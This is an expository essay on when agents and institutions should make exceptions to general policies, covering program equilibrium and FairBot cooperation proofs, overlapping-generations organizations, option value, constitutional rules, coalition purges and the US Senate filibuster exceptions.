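Some people who discuss these problems doubt that a CDT agent would give its successor an exception for old predictions. They argue that the agent wants the successor that will end up richest, and that in both rows of the table, a successor without the exception ends up at least as rich as one with it.

Unlike the table, a CDT agent holds old predictions fixed when it compares successors. By that reckoning, the exception earns an extra $1,000 whenever the prediction is old and loses nothing otherwise. The objection would work if creating a successor led the predictor to make a new prediction, but then the prediction would no longer be old.

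The doubters have a better case if the agent can't specify its successor's behaviour case by case. Standard CDT doesn't cover self-modification, so we have to assume which programs the agent can write. Suppose it can only choose between a program that always takes one box and a program that always takes both. By CDT's calculation, the one-boxer earns $979,000 more than the two-boxer each time the predictor reads the new program, and $1,000 less each time the predictor read the old one. The agent should choose the one-boxer unless it expects more than 979 predictions based on the old program for every one based on the new program.

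The same figures apply if the successor might mistake a new prediction for an old one. Assuming the predictor foresees the mistake, the exception is worth including only if fewer than about one in a thousand of the predictions the successor takes to be old are really new. The exception therefore follows from CDT, but only for an agent that can draft it precisely and trust its successor to apply it almost perfectly.

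### When the exception shuts out the successor

Other exceptions depend on who the other party is, and these can exclude an agent's own successor. Suppose the town council works only with councils whose standing orders match its own word for word. If new councillors correct a spelling mistake in the town's standing orders, its existing partners, which follow the same rule, will refuse to work with it.

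Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied a policy like this for computer programs. Two people each submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma for them. Because programs are files, each one can read the other before choosing. Tennenholtz considers a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both people submit this program, both programs cooperate and each person gets 2 points. If one person submits a different program, the other person's program defects, and the person who switched gets at most 1 point. The pair is therefore a *program equilibrium*, meaning that neither person can gain by submitting a different program.

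Tennenholtz also proved that the same method can support many other outcomes, so exact matching can preserve a poor arrangement as well as a good one. It works for any payoffs the players could reach with their own, possibly random, choices, provided that each gets at least what the others can't stop her from getting. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. Two programs that each toss a coin between cooperating and defecting, and always defect against anything but an exact copy, earn 1.5 each on average, and neither owner can do better by switching.

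*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and warns that a population of such programs would be like an all-out war between incompatible cliques. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that the original program would defect against a copy with an added comment, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs.

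CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which discourages improvements. Suppose a hundred people use CliqueBot and one of them finds a change worth an extra 0.5 points per game. If everyone adopted it, each would get 2.5 points instead of 2. But the first person to adopt it would meet only defectors and get 1.5, so nobody wants to go first. CliqueBot could include a list of other programs to cooperate with, but its author can't list a successor that nobody has written yet.

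### Recognizing a successor by what it does

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responds to what other programs do, however their code is written. Running the other program to see what it does fails if both programs try it, because each then has to simulate the other simulating it, and so on forever.

Their program FairBot instead tries to prove, from the standard axioms for whole numbers (Peano arithmetic), that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues use a proof by Vladimir Slepnev to show that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Without that proof, mutual defection would seem equally plausible.

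The proof relies on Löb's theorem, which the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. If Peano arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S itself. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
2. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of A, so a proof of A would make B true. Likewise, a proof of B would make A true.
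3. A proof of "A and B" would give us a proof of each, so it would make both true.
4. Step 3 follows from how the programs work, so Peano arithmetic can prove it. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

There is no matching argument for defection, because FairBot defects only when it finds no proof of cooperation, not when it finds a proof of something else. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

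The proof doesn't require the two programs to have the same code. Barasz and colleagues note that FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms. Its owner can therefore fix a bug without losing its partners' cooperation, as long as the partners can still prove that the new version will cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines whether programs with different designs can cooperate. One of these programs cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's.

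Some successors would still lose out. Barasz and colleagues consider it a fault that FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, which it could safely exploit. They prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators. If FairBot's owner replaced it with a program that always cooperated, PrudentBot would exploit the replacement.

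A successor can also be too complicated for mutual cooperation. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of programs that resemble FairBot but are increasingly hard to reason about. They report that if a program of the same general type as FairBot or PrudentBot defects against unconditional defectors, it will fail to reach mutual cooperation with programs far enough along in the series.

No real program can search for proofs forever, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that two copies of a FairBot with a limited search still cooperate if the limit is high enough. The more serious limitations are that each program needs a reliable copy of the other's code and that the search may take impractically long. Barasz and colleagues say their theorems show that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical. They add that applying the theorems to governments or companies would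 not be straightforward.

### Supporting people who are about to leave

A member of a human organization also depends on her successors, who decide how to treat her when she is old and has little left to offer. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argues that an organization with no end date can get more cooperation from its members than a single encounter would, even though every member eventually leaves. He also shows that giving the youngest workers the hardest tasks can be best. Dickson and Shepsle, in *Working and Shirking*, credit him with the first proof of one of their results and present a version of the model that is easy to work through.

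Suppose a committee has four members who each serve four years, and a new member replaces the longest-serving one every year. A member who works in a given year gives up 3 units of effort and produces 1 unit of benefit for each of the four members, including herself. She is therefore 2 units worse off if she works, whatever the others do. But each member gets 4 − 3 = 1 if all four work and 0 if nobody does.

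The committee's rule is that members work for their first few years and then stop. If anyone breaks the rule, nobody ever works again.

| Years of work the rule requires | Result in each working year | Result in each exempt year | Total over four years | Will members follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | yes |
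| 4 | 1 | – | 4 | no |

Under the three-year rule, a third-year member who works gets 0 this year and 3 next year. If she doesn't work, she gets 2 this year from the two who do and nothing next year, so she works. Her work partly supports a fourth-year member who will leave before he can repay her, but she does it because next year's juniors will support her on the same terms. Unlike the retiring seller in Kreps's model, she has a reason to work even without a good name to sell.

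A rule that members work all four years would be best for everyone, but it fails because a fourth-year member gets 1 if she works and 3 if she doesn't, and she will have left before the others can punish her. Dickson and Shepsle conclude that any workable rule has to exempt members from work at the end of their time in the organization. This narrow exception reduces each member's total by only 1 unit.

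Excluding leavers from the *benefits* is much more damaging. If the committee decides that fourth-year members will get nothing, since they can no longer help or harm anyone, the three-year rule fails. A third-year member who works now gets 0 this year and 0 next year, while one who doesn't work gets 2 this year, so she stops working. The two-year rule also fails, because a first-year member would get −1 − 1 + 2 = 0 over her career by following it and 1 by breaking it. Under the one-year rule, members get −2 + 1 + 1 = 0, the same as if nobody had ever worked. The exclusion takes benefits only from members with no power, but it weakens everyone's incentive to work because they all expect to reach their fourth year.

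Exemptions from work do less damage if everyone can see who is entitled to them. Dickson and Shepsle note that organizations often mark the start of retirement with a ceremony. Breaks in mid-career are harder to manage, because other members have to be able to tell a sabbatical from shirking. (Members in mid-career may also want to vote for fewer years of work, but that is a question about majorities.)

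The arrangement also works only if nobody knows which year will be the last. If the committee is certain to close in ten years, members in the tenth year have no later juniors to reward them, so they won't work. Members in the ninth year then have nothing to lose by stopping, and so on back to the present.

The threat that nobody will ever work again may not be believable either. Prescott and Ríos-Rull (2000) argue in *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations* that if people's beliefs are rational, any later generation in the founders' situation must do as well as the founders did. If the founders could start an arrangement from nothing, later members could presumably restart it after a breakdown. But a member who expects a quick restart has less to lose by shirking, and she might even present her own refusal to support today's seniors as a new start.

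### An experiment with a chain of strangers

Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, tested a simpler chain with 77 participants at Tilburg University. The participants moved one after another, each making at most one choice after seeing all the earlier ones. Choosing A supported the previous participant, and choosing B did not. After each choice there was a 90% chance that the chain would continue. The payoffs were in Dutch guilders:

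| Your choice | If the next participant chooses A | If the next participant chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 15 |
| B | 70 | 30 |

The previous participant has already moved and can't repay you, so if you made an exception for people who can't repay you, you would always choose B. Choosing A makes sense only if it changes what the next participant does. If she will copy you, you get 50 by choosing A and 30 by choosing B.

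Only 5 of 31 choices (16%) were A. Offerman and colleagues then gave a second group an earlier participant's advice to choose A as long as everyone before them had done so. In this group, 11 of 30 choices (37%) were A, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Participants in this group rewarded support to some extent, choosing A 60% of the time after an A and 29% of the time after a B. This was not enough to make support worthwhile, since those who chose A earned 36 guilders on average and those who chose B earned 42.50.

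Participants also wrote down full strategies, and Offerman and colleagues simulated long chains by putting these in random order a million times. With the advice, cooperation started at 37% but fell to 7%, below the steady 18% without it. About two-fifths of the participants who had received the advice wrote that they would always choose B. In the simulations, one such strategy was enough to stop all later players who strictly followed the advice from cooperating.

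Most of the participants who invented their own conditional strategies made them more forgiving. Many copied only the most recent choice. But someone who chose B to punish the previous participant then looks the same as someone who chose B out of greed. Two participants addressed this by writing strategies that punished defectors but spared anyone who had only been punishing a defector.

The experiment is weak evidence about real organizations, whose members have years to learn how others behave. It does show that people can fail to support their predecessors even when everyone would gain from a habit of doing so, and that a strict rule can make the failure worse.

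### When the successor has different values

So far no successor has come to care about the party that an exception excludes. If one does, ending the exception will not undo any permanent harm it has already done.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a similar problem about land. You can develop a wilderness later if you preserve it now, but you can't undo the development. So if you might later learn more about what the wilderness is worth, you have an extra reason to wait, even if you don't mind taking risks. Economists call the extra value of waiting quasi-option value. The OECD explains that it requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn.

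Suppose the town council's policy is to fund a school in every community. It considers making an exception by closing the school in a small community, whose language would then die out. This would save 1 unit in the current council's term and 1 in the next. The current council puts no value on the language, but there is a 30% chance that the next council will see its loss as a harm of 6 units. For now, we count that harm in full.

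| Plan | If the next council doesn't value the language (70%) | If it does (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the school now | 2 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 0.2 |
| Keep it open for both terms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep it open now and let the next council decide | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

A council that considered only the first two plans would close the school. The third plan is better than either, because the next council can close the school if it still sees no value in the language. Closing now is the best plan only if the chance of a change in values is below 20%, or below 33% if the council does not have the option to wait.

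### Why care what a successor will value?

The current council could reply that the 6 units are somebody else's concern. If it gives them no weight, closing the school now is worth 2 units and waiting is worth 0.7. The chance that the next council will value the language then becomes a reason to close the school now, since such a council would keep it open. In this example, waiting is the better plan only if the current council gives the next council's values at least 72% of the weight it gives its own.

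The best reason for the current council to give weight to its successor's values is that the next council may have learned something. It may have heard the language's poetry, or seen how much the school matters to the people who use it. If the current council would share those values once it knew these things, they are evidence about what it should care about now. This is close to Arrow and Fisher's original problem, where the decision-maker is unsure what the wilderness is worth.

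Values can also change for reasons the current council would reject, such as a lobby bribing the next council or a fashion spreading through the town. The current council has no reason of this kind to defer to such changes. If it thinks only half of the possible changes would come from learning, it might weight the 6 units at 50%. Closing the school would then be worth 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.1 units, more than the 0.7 from waiting.

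There is also an argument from fairness. Councillors usually want later councils to finish their projects and keep their promises, so they can hardly claim that the wishes of a council that isn't in office don't matter. I think this is a good moral argument, but a council that doesn't care about fairness can ignore it, because the next council can't punish its predecessor unless some of the old members stay on, as they do in Cremer's organizations.

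Option value can favour an exception over the broad policy. If the council's broad policy were to give every community permanent ownership of the land under its school, the policy would be the irreversible choice. A later council might need one of those sites for a hospital, and leaving that site out for now would keep that option open.

The council might also make the exception reversible. Suppose it records the language and keeps the building, so that the next council could reopen the school and revive the language for 2 units. Closing the school now would save 1 unit this term. Next term it would save another 1 if the new council also didn't value the language, and cost 2 if it did, for an average total saving of 1 + 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.1 units. Closing now is better than waiting, even if the current council gives its successor's values full weight, as long as reopening costs less than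 about 3.3 units.

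## What happens to exceptions when coalitions change?

A later coalition may use an exception against one of the parties that wrote it. For example, if two of the three parties on a council agree to ignore the third party's voters, the third party can later make a deal with one of them to ignore the other's voters instead.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a theory of constitutions on this kind of uncertainty in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they ask which voting rules a self-interested person would choose for her community before she knows what decisions it will face. She can't predict whether she will be on the winning side of any particular issue, so she has no reason to vote for rules that favour one class or interest. They compare her to someone agreeing on the rules of a game before play starts.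 No player knows which rule will help him in a particular round, so all the players want rules that make a good game for the average player.

### How many people should have to agree?

In Buchanan and Tullock's account, a person choosing how many people must agree to a decision weighs two costs. The first is what she expects to lose when others make decisions that go against her. Suppose any resident of a town of 100 households can have her own street repaired at public expense. She will want a repair that costs 100 units even if it is worth only 10 to her, because her share of the bill is 1. Everyone else reasons the same way, so they all pay for too many repairs. Requiring more people to agree reduces this cost, and requiring everyone to agree removes it.

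Reaching agreement also takes time and effort, and takes more as the number of members who must agree grows. The increase is slow at first, because the others can replace a member who demands too much, but steep near unanimity, when every member can hold out for most of the benefit.

The best rule for her is the one with the lowest total. This table uses invented figures for a committee of five. The last column assumes that a ban on laws that single people out would halve her expected losses from other people's decisions.

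| Members who must agree | Expected loss from others' decisions | Cost of reaching agreement | Total | Total if laws can't single people out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

She wants to require four members' agreement without the ban, but only three with it. Buchanan and Tullock make the same point without numbers, arguing that the more general a community's laws are, the less its members need the protection of a large required majority. They also see nothing special about requiring just over half. They think people should demand near-unanimity for decisions that could take their property, and accept less for most ordinary public business.

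### When would someone want a partisan rule?

Buchanan and Tullock list what would have to be true for a person to support a rule designed to favour her own side. She would have to foresee which issues will arise and how they will turn out under the best general rule, dislike some of those results, and know of another rule that would improve them. Her gains on these issues would have to exceed her losses on all other issues, including ones she can't foresee. Everyone else would also have to agree to the rule.

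Buchanan and Tullock's argument depends heavily on the last condition, that a constitution needs unanimous consent. Under that condition, a rule that openly favours one side would never pass, however certain its supporters were of benefiting from it. Few real constitutions are adopted unanimously. If a majority can write the rules alone, only its members' uncertainty about whether they will benefit can stop them from adopting a partisan rule.

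That uncertainty can be missing. Buchanan and Tullock say their analysis has little relevance to a society where divisions of class, race, religion or ethnicity are so sharp that people can predict the coalitions, and where one coalition already has the upper hand. On purely economic grounds, members of a dominant group would never choose to give the others an equal say. Buchanan and Tullock add that the problem shouldn't be exaggerated, because coalitions tend to be temporary as long as people can move between groups.

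### Three groups and a shifting majority

To see how temporary coalitions have to be, suppose a town has three groups, and in each round any two can take 9 units from the third. The two receive 3 units each, and the remaining 3 are wasted.

If each group is equally likely to be the victim, it gains 3 units two-thirds of the time and loses 9 units one-third of the time. That is an average loss of 1 unit per round, so all three groups would be better off under a rule against taking. If instead a group expects to be in the majority with probability q, its average result is

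3q − 9(1 − q) = 12q − 9,

which is positive only if q is above 75%. In a lasting alliance q is 100%, and each of the two allies gains 3 units in every round.

The calculation is different for a group already in the majority, because it can collect its 3 units immediately and may not lose anything for years. Suppose the coalition has a chance c of breaking up in each round after the first. If it breaks up, the victim replaces one of the two allies, each equally likely to become the new victim. Suppose also that a group values a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff now. The table shows the total value of a policy of taking for each group, compared with a permanent rule against taking.

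| Chance that the coalition breaks up in each round (c) | Value to a member of today's majority | Value to today's victim |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +30 | −90 |
| 10% | +7.0 | −44.0 |
| 20% | +0.8 | −31.6 |
| 30% | −2.1 | −25.8 |

The majority prefers the rule only if c is above 22%. For a group that values the next round at β times the present one, the threshold is 2(1 − β)/β, which is about 11% if β is 0.95 and 50% if β is 0.8. So a majority that is certain it will eventually lose power can still prefer to exploit the minority in the meantime.

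The comparison assumes that the rule would also bind later majorities. Without such a rule, a majority that chooses not to take from the minority gives up 3 units per round and may still lose 9 when it becomes the minority itself. On these figures, its restraint makes sense if later majorities will copy it, for instance because everyone expects that once one majority takes, all later ones will too. The threshold is then 22% again, because today's majority is choosing between 0 in every round and the values in the table.

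### The generality principle

In *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998), Buchanan and Congleton argue that majority rule by its nature leads to unequal treatment, because an unconstrained coalition will favour its own members at other people's expense. They propose a constitutional rule, the *generality principle*, that would prohibit majorities from treating different people and groups differently.

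In the three-group town, the principle would forbid taking 9 units from one group to pay the other two. A majority could still collect 3 units from every group and share the proceeds equally, but a third of the money would be wasted as before, and each group would get back only 2 units. All three would lose 1 unit in every round, so no majority would vote for it. The average loss is the same as when the groups took turns as victims, but under the principle every member of the majority also pays for the waste.

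Buchanan and Congleton call this kind of argument a defence of generality on grounds of political efficiency rather than fairness. De Jasay describes the hoped-for benefit in *On Treating Like Cases Alike*, his review of their book. If coalitions could no longer take wealth from each other, there would be no winning or losing coalitions and no reason to waste resources fighting over who gets what. He calls the book enormously ambitious and thinks the strain of that ambition occasionally shows.

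The principle is hard to apply to worthwhile projects that help only part of the population. Suppose a flood wall costs 6 units and is worth 10 to a town's riverside group but nothing to its other two groups. If the principle requires a wall for each group, the town will spend 18 units to gain 10. If it allows one wall and an equal tax of 2 units per group, the riverside group gains 8 and the others lose 2 each, which is much like the special treatment the principle was supposed to prevent. The town can avoid both results by charging the riverside group the full 6 units, which leaves that group 4 units better off and the others unaffected. Buchanan and Tullock had already suggested user prices and taxes in proportion to benefit as substitutes for requiring larger majorities.

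It is harder to say what counts as treating people alike. A ban on keeping chickens applies to everyone in town, even if only one neighbourhood keeps any, so a majority could use it to harm that neighbourhood without naming any group. A court could look at a law's effects as well as its wording, but almost every law affects some people more than others, so somebody has to decide which differences matter. The generality principle therefore works best for taxes and payments, where it is relatively easy to see who gains and loses. For other laws, it moves part of the argument from the legislature to whoever interprets the principle.

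### Why members may refuse to expel a rival

Things other than uncertainty can also restrain a majority. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study rulers who know exactly how strong everyone is and have no constitution or court to protect them.

In a simple version of their model, each person has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half of the total can permanently expel everyone else, and those who remain can then do the same to each other. Each person's first priority is to avoid expulsion, and the second is to hold as large a share of the remaining power as possible. Nobody can make binding promises about what they will do later.

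With two people, the stronger simply expels the weaker. Now suppose there are three, with powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them have a majority and could expel the third:

1. If 3 and 4 expel 5, then 4 will have more than half of the remaining power and will expel 3. So 3 refuses to take part.
2. If 3 and 5 expel 4, then 5 will expel 3. So 3 refuses again.
3. If 4 and 5 expel 3, then 5 will expel 4. So 4 refuses.

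All three therefore stay. Such a coalition is *self-enforcing*, meaning that any subgroup strong enough to expel the others would itself break up afterwards. The members tolerate each other because if any two expelled the third, the weaker of the two would be expelled next.

Small changes in power can end this restraint, as one can check by repeating the same reasoning with other numbers.

| Powers | Who remains | Reason |
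|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | all three | every plot needs somebody who would be next |
| 3, 4, 6.9 | all three | the strongest still has just under half |
| 3, 4, 7.1 | 7.1 alone | the strongest now has just over half |
| 0.5, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | these three can safely expel the weakest |
| 1.5, 3, 4, 5 | 1.5, 3, 4 | these three can safely expel the strongest |

In the last two rows, a newcomer joins the original three. With a power of 0.5, he is too weak to help anyone, and the others expel him. With a power of 1.5, he can replace the strongest member, 5, who was safe before the newcomer arrived. The newcomer, 3 and 4 together have 8.5 of the 13.5 units of power, enough to expel 5. Once 5 has gone, none of them can plot against another without one of the plotters being expelled next. All three also prefer expelling 5 to expelling someone weaker, because each ends up with a larger share of power.

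The size of a group matters as well as its members' strength. If seven people have almost equal power, they are all safe. Any purge would continue until only three were left, so only three people could gain from starting one, and three out of seven are not a majority. But if one of the seven dies, the three strongest of the remaining six will hold slightly more than half of the power. Those three can now carry out a purge and survive it, so they will remove the other three.

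This gives an agent a reason not to make an exception of a rival who looks easy to remove. Before helping to expel him, it should work out who the remaining members could expel next. The reasoning requires members to look several steps ahead and to know each other's power fairly well. It also requires that they can't guarantee each other's safety. If 4 and 5 could sign an enforceable agreement to share power after getting rid of 3, they would both gain by expelling him. The model is therefore better suited to a group of plotters than to a legislature whose members can rely on elections and courts, and losers in a democracy usually get another chance. (Parties who never join a winning coalition at all are a separate problem.)

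### Do rulers who expect to lose office accept constraints?

In the three-group example, a group should accept a general rule if its chance of being in the majority is below 75%. A real government can limit later governments by creating a court with the power of constitutional review, the power to decide whether laws and government actions comply with the constitution. This limits the present government too, so it isn't obvious why any government would do it.

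Ginsburg, in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, argues that judicial review works as insurance for politicians who expect to lose power. They give up some freedom while in office in exchange for protection when they are out of office. He predicts that politicians who are less certain of their future when they write the constitution will create stronger courts.

A court insures a government against losing power only if it can restrain the next government. Suppose a court would always stop the present government from taking 3 units from its opponents if it keeps power, but would have only a 50% chance of stopping its successor from taking 9 units from it if it loses. The court is worth having only if the government's chance of keeping power is below 60%, compared with 75% for a court that always works. A government that expects its successor to ignore the court, or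 to fill it with allies, has little reason to accept one.

Italy shows how a party's views can change with its prospects. When Italians were writing their constitution after the Second World War, the Christian Democrats supported a constitutional court, while the Communists and Socialists opposed it as contrary to popular sovereignty. After the Christian Democrats won power, they delayed setting up the court, and the left, now in opposition, came to champion it. The Christian Democrats behaved much as the insurance account predicts. The left's initial opposition is harder to explain that way, unless the left expected to win.

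*Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (Ginsburg and Versteeg 2014) tested the account on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. Its statistical model includes fixed effects for each country, which remove the influence of anything about the country that stays the same, such as its geography, so the results depend on changes over time. The model also includes a spatial lag, which allows a country's decision to depend on what related countries have done, to separate imitation from domestic causes.

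They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives the adoption of review. *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* also tested three rival explanations and found no general evidence for any of them:

- Ideas: countries adopt review because people come to believe in rights and limited government.
- Federalism: countries with strong regional governments need a referee between the regions and the centre.
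- Diffusion: countries adopt review because it has become an international norm.

This is good evidence that review and electoral competition go together, across far more countries than case studies could cover. It is weaker evidence about politicians' motives, because fixed effects can't remove the influence of things that change at the same time as electoral competition. After a dictatorship falls, for example, a country may hold its first contested elections and also want courts that could prevent another dictatorship. Competition and review would then appear together even if no politician was thinking about insurance.

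Uncertainty is also difficult to measure. *Duration of the Constitution-Making Process as an Indicator of Post-Constitutional Political Uncertainty* reports that most studies of the insurance account, including Ginsburg and Versteeg's, use the gap in seats between the two largest parties, on the assumption that a small gap means the leading party could easily lose. The paper argues that seat shares are a poor guide while a country is still designing its constitution, and uses the length of the negotiations instead. This criticism seems right, since a party can dominate the assembly that writes a constitution and still not know how it will do under the new electoral system. But the length of negotiations is also an imperfect measure, because they can be long for other reasons, such as a dispute over language or religion.

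By contrast, *Explaining Constitutional Change*, which examined changes to constitutional protections for judicial independence in up to 100 countries between 1950 and 2005, found only weak evidence for the insurance account but strong evidence that the characteristics of individual leaders matter. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because one explains why countries give courts the power to review laws and the other explains how well constitutions protect judges from interference. Still, politicians who wanted insurance would presumably want judges whom the next government couldn't dismiss.

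The legal tradition a country inherits also affects what kind of court it creates. Civil-law countries have been more likely than common-law countries to set up a separate constitutional court. Ginsburg and Versteeg report in *Models of Constitutional Review* that nearly three-quarters of the constitutions in force provide for constitutional review, including those of many non-democracies. Rulers who never expect to lose an election don't need a court as insurance against electoral defeat, but they may fear a coup or want a court for other reasons, such as reassuring investors.

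Overall, politicians who face real competition seem more willing to accept some general constraints, but expecting to lose office is only one of several reasons for accepting them. A written constraint also may not restrain anyone in practice.

### The exceptions to the filibuster

The United States Senate is a useful case because its majority changes often and can write exceptions to the Senate's own rules. Senators can normally debate a proposal for as long as they like, so a minority can *filibuster*, or prolong debate to block a vote. Since 1975, ending debate on most business has taken 60 of the 100 votes. The rule protects whichever party is in the minority. It has long had exceptions, including one from 1974 for certain budget bills.

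Formally changing the rule is very difficult because ending debate on a rule change takes two-thirds of the senators voting. But a simple majority can change how the Senate applies the rule. A senator claims that a certain kind of business needs only a simple majority, the presiding officer rules against the claim, and the majority votes to overturn the ruling. The text of the rule stays the same, but the vote sets a precedent that the Senate then follows.

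| Date | Majority | Exception | What the other party did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Democrats | A simple majority can end debate on all nominations except those to the Supreme Court | Republicans kept it and used it for President Trump's nominees from 2017 |
| April 2017 | Republicans | The same for Supreme Court nominations | Democrats kept it and used it to confirm Ketanji Brown Jackson in 2022 |
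| April 2019 | Republicans | At most 2 further hours of debate, down from 30, on district judges and most lower-ranking executive nominees | Democrats kept it and used it for President Biden's nominees |
| September 2025 | Republicans | The Senate can confirm lower-ranking executive nominees in large groups | Democrats have not held the majority since |

In 2013, Democrats argued that Republicans were blocking well-qualified nominees simply to deny President Obama appointments, especially to an important appeals court in Washington. Republicans replied that the court had too little work to need more judges, and that Democrats had started blocking appeals-court nominees under President George W. Bush. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, warned Democrats that they would regret the rule change sooner than they expected, and Republicans won the Senate a year later.

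In 2017, Republicans said they were extending a precedent that Democrats had set. Democrats pointed out that Republicans had refused to hold a hearing for Merrick Garland, Obama's 2016 Supreme Court nominee. In 2025, Republicans complained that Democrats were forcing separate votes on even routine nominees, and Democrats answered that many of the nominees were unqualified and needed scrutiny.

Each party kept the exceptions it had opposed. The three justices the Senate confirmed during Trump's first term received 54, 50 and 52 votes, too few to overcome a determined filibuster under the old rule. Democrats had left Supreme Court nominations out of their exception in 2013, but the next majority didn't keep that limit.

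The exception for nominations has not yet expanded to cover all legislation. In January 2022, Democrats tried to let a voting-rights bill pass without 60 votes, but two of their own senators joined the Republicans to defeat the attempt. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, Trump urged Republican senators to abolish the filibuster for legislation. Their leader, John Thune, refused, and several Republicans argued that Democrats would benefit from abolition once they regained power. Buchanan and Tullock would expect this reasoning from people who are unsure of their future position. Still, the limits on legislation have weakened in places. In May 2025, Republicans used a simple-majority procedure to cancel California's permission to set its own vehicle emissions standards, although a government watchdog had concluded that the procedure didn't apply.

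It seems likely that the 2013 exception caused the one in 2017, since Republicans used the same procedure and cited the same precedent. But Republicans had already threatened to end filibusters of judicial nominees in 2005, before a bipartisan group of senators agreed on a compromise. The parties have also grown further apart, which would give every majority more reason to make exceptions, whatever the last one did. Separating these explanations would require knowing what Republicans would have done in 2017 if Democrats had kept the old rule. Comparing many legislatures under similar pressure, some of which made an exception and some of which didn't, would provide better evidence than this single case.

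Whether Democrats made a mistake in 2013 depends on how much their exception raised the chance that Republicans would end the filibuster for Supreme Court nominees. Suppose Democrats gained 3 units from the exception, because it let them confirm judges who would serve for life, and would lose 9 units if Republicans ended the Supreme Court filibuster. If there was a 60% chance of Republicans ending it anyway and the precedent raised this to 80%, the expected loss from the exception was 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 units, so it was worth making. If the precedent raised the chance from 20% to 80%, the expected loss was 5.4 units, and Democrats should have kept the old rule. Republicans did end it in 2017, which is consistent with both pairs of figures.

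## Does it pay to protect parties who cannot now help or harm the agent?

A Senate minority can win the next election, so the majority has some reason to treat it with care. Other parties, such as animals and people with severe lifelong disabilities, will probably never have power over the agent.

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume gives the classic statement of this hard case. He imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak in body and mind to ever resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. For Hume, the rules of justice get their authority from their usefulness to society, and rules restraining us towards these creatures would be useless to us.

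Hume thinks animals are plainly in this position. He says Europeans were tempted to imagine that Native Americans were too, and threw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity, in dealing with them. In many nations, he writes, men have reduced women to something like slavery and are strong enough when united to keep them there, but women can usually break up the men's alliance and gain a share of society's rights. In both human examples, the stronger party treated a case as settled when it wasn't, and had an obvious motive for that mistake.

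Hume also expects the rules of justice to spread from a family to a society of several families, and then to separate societies once they start dealing with each other. A foreigner who doesn't matter strategically today may therefore matter when trade begins. But this gives us no strategic reason to protect Hume's imaginary creatures, who by definition will never be able to do anything to us.

### Why mutual advantage leaves some people out

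Some philosophers think that justice consists of rules that leave everyone who follows them better off than if nobody did. Each person shows others restraint because they would otherwise stop showing it to her. In *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, Eriksson (2022) points out two ways to fall outside such an arrangement. Some people need to take more from the common product than they can add to it, so the others lose by sharing with them, while people who can't do any damage by ignoring the rules give the others nothing to gain by showing them restraint.

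Gauthier, who based his theory of constrained maximization on mutual advantage, accepted this result. *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (Sugden, 2019) quotes him as placing animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities outside a morality of this kind. Critics reply with the Vulnerability Objection, which holds that a theory can't be a theory of justice if it gives nothing to the people who most need protection.

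One reply to the objection is that justice does not need rough equality of power. Andreou (2017), in *Advantage, Restraint, and the Circumstances of Justice*, argues that rules restraining what people may take can benefit everyone even when their power is very unequal. Suppose a lord can seize his tenants' whole harvest, but they grow only 2 units if they expect him to. If they trust him to take only 30%, they grow 10, so he gets 3 units instead of 2 and they keep 7. The lord gains from the rule although nobody can force him to follow it. These tenants are weak but productive, however, so they still matter to him strategically.

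### A game between two neighbours

Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, argues that the objection depends on a *Contribution Requirement*, the assumption that only people who contribute to the benefits of justice are owed a share of them. He thinks the theory does not need this requirement. A simplified game shows why it can sometimes do without it.

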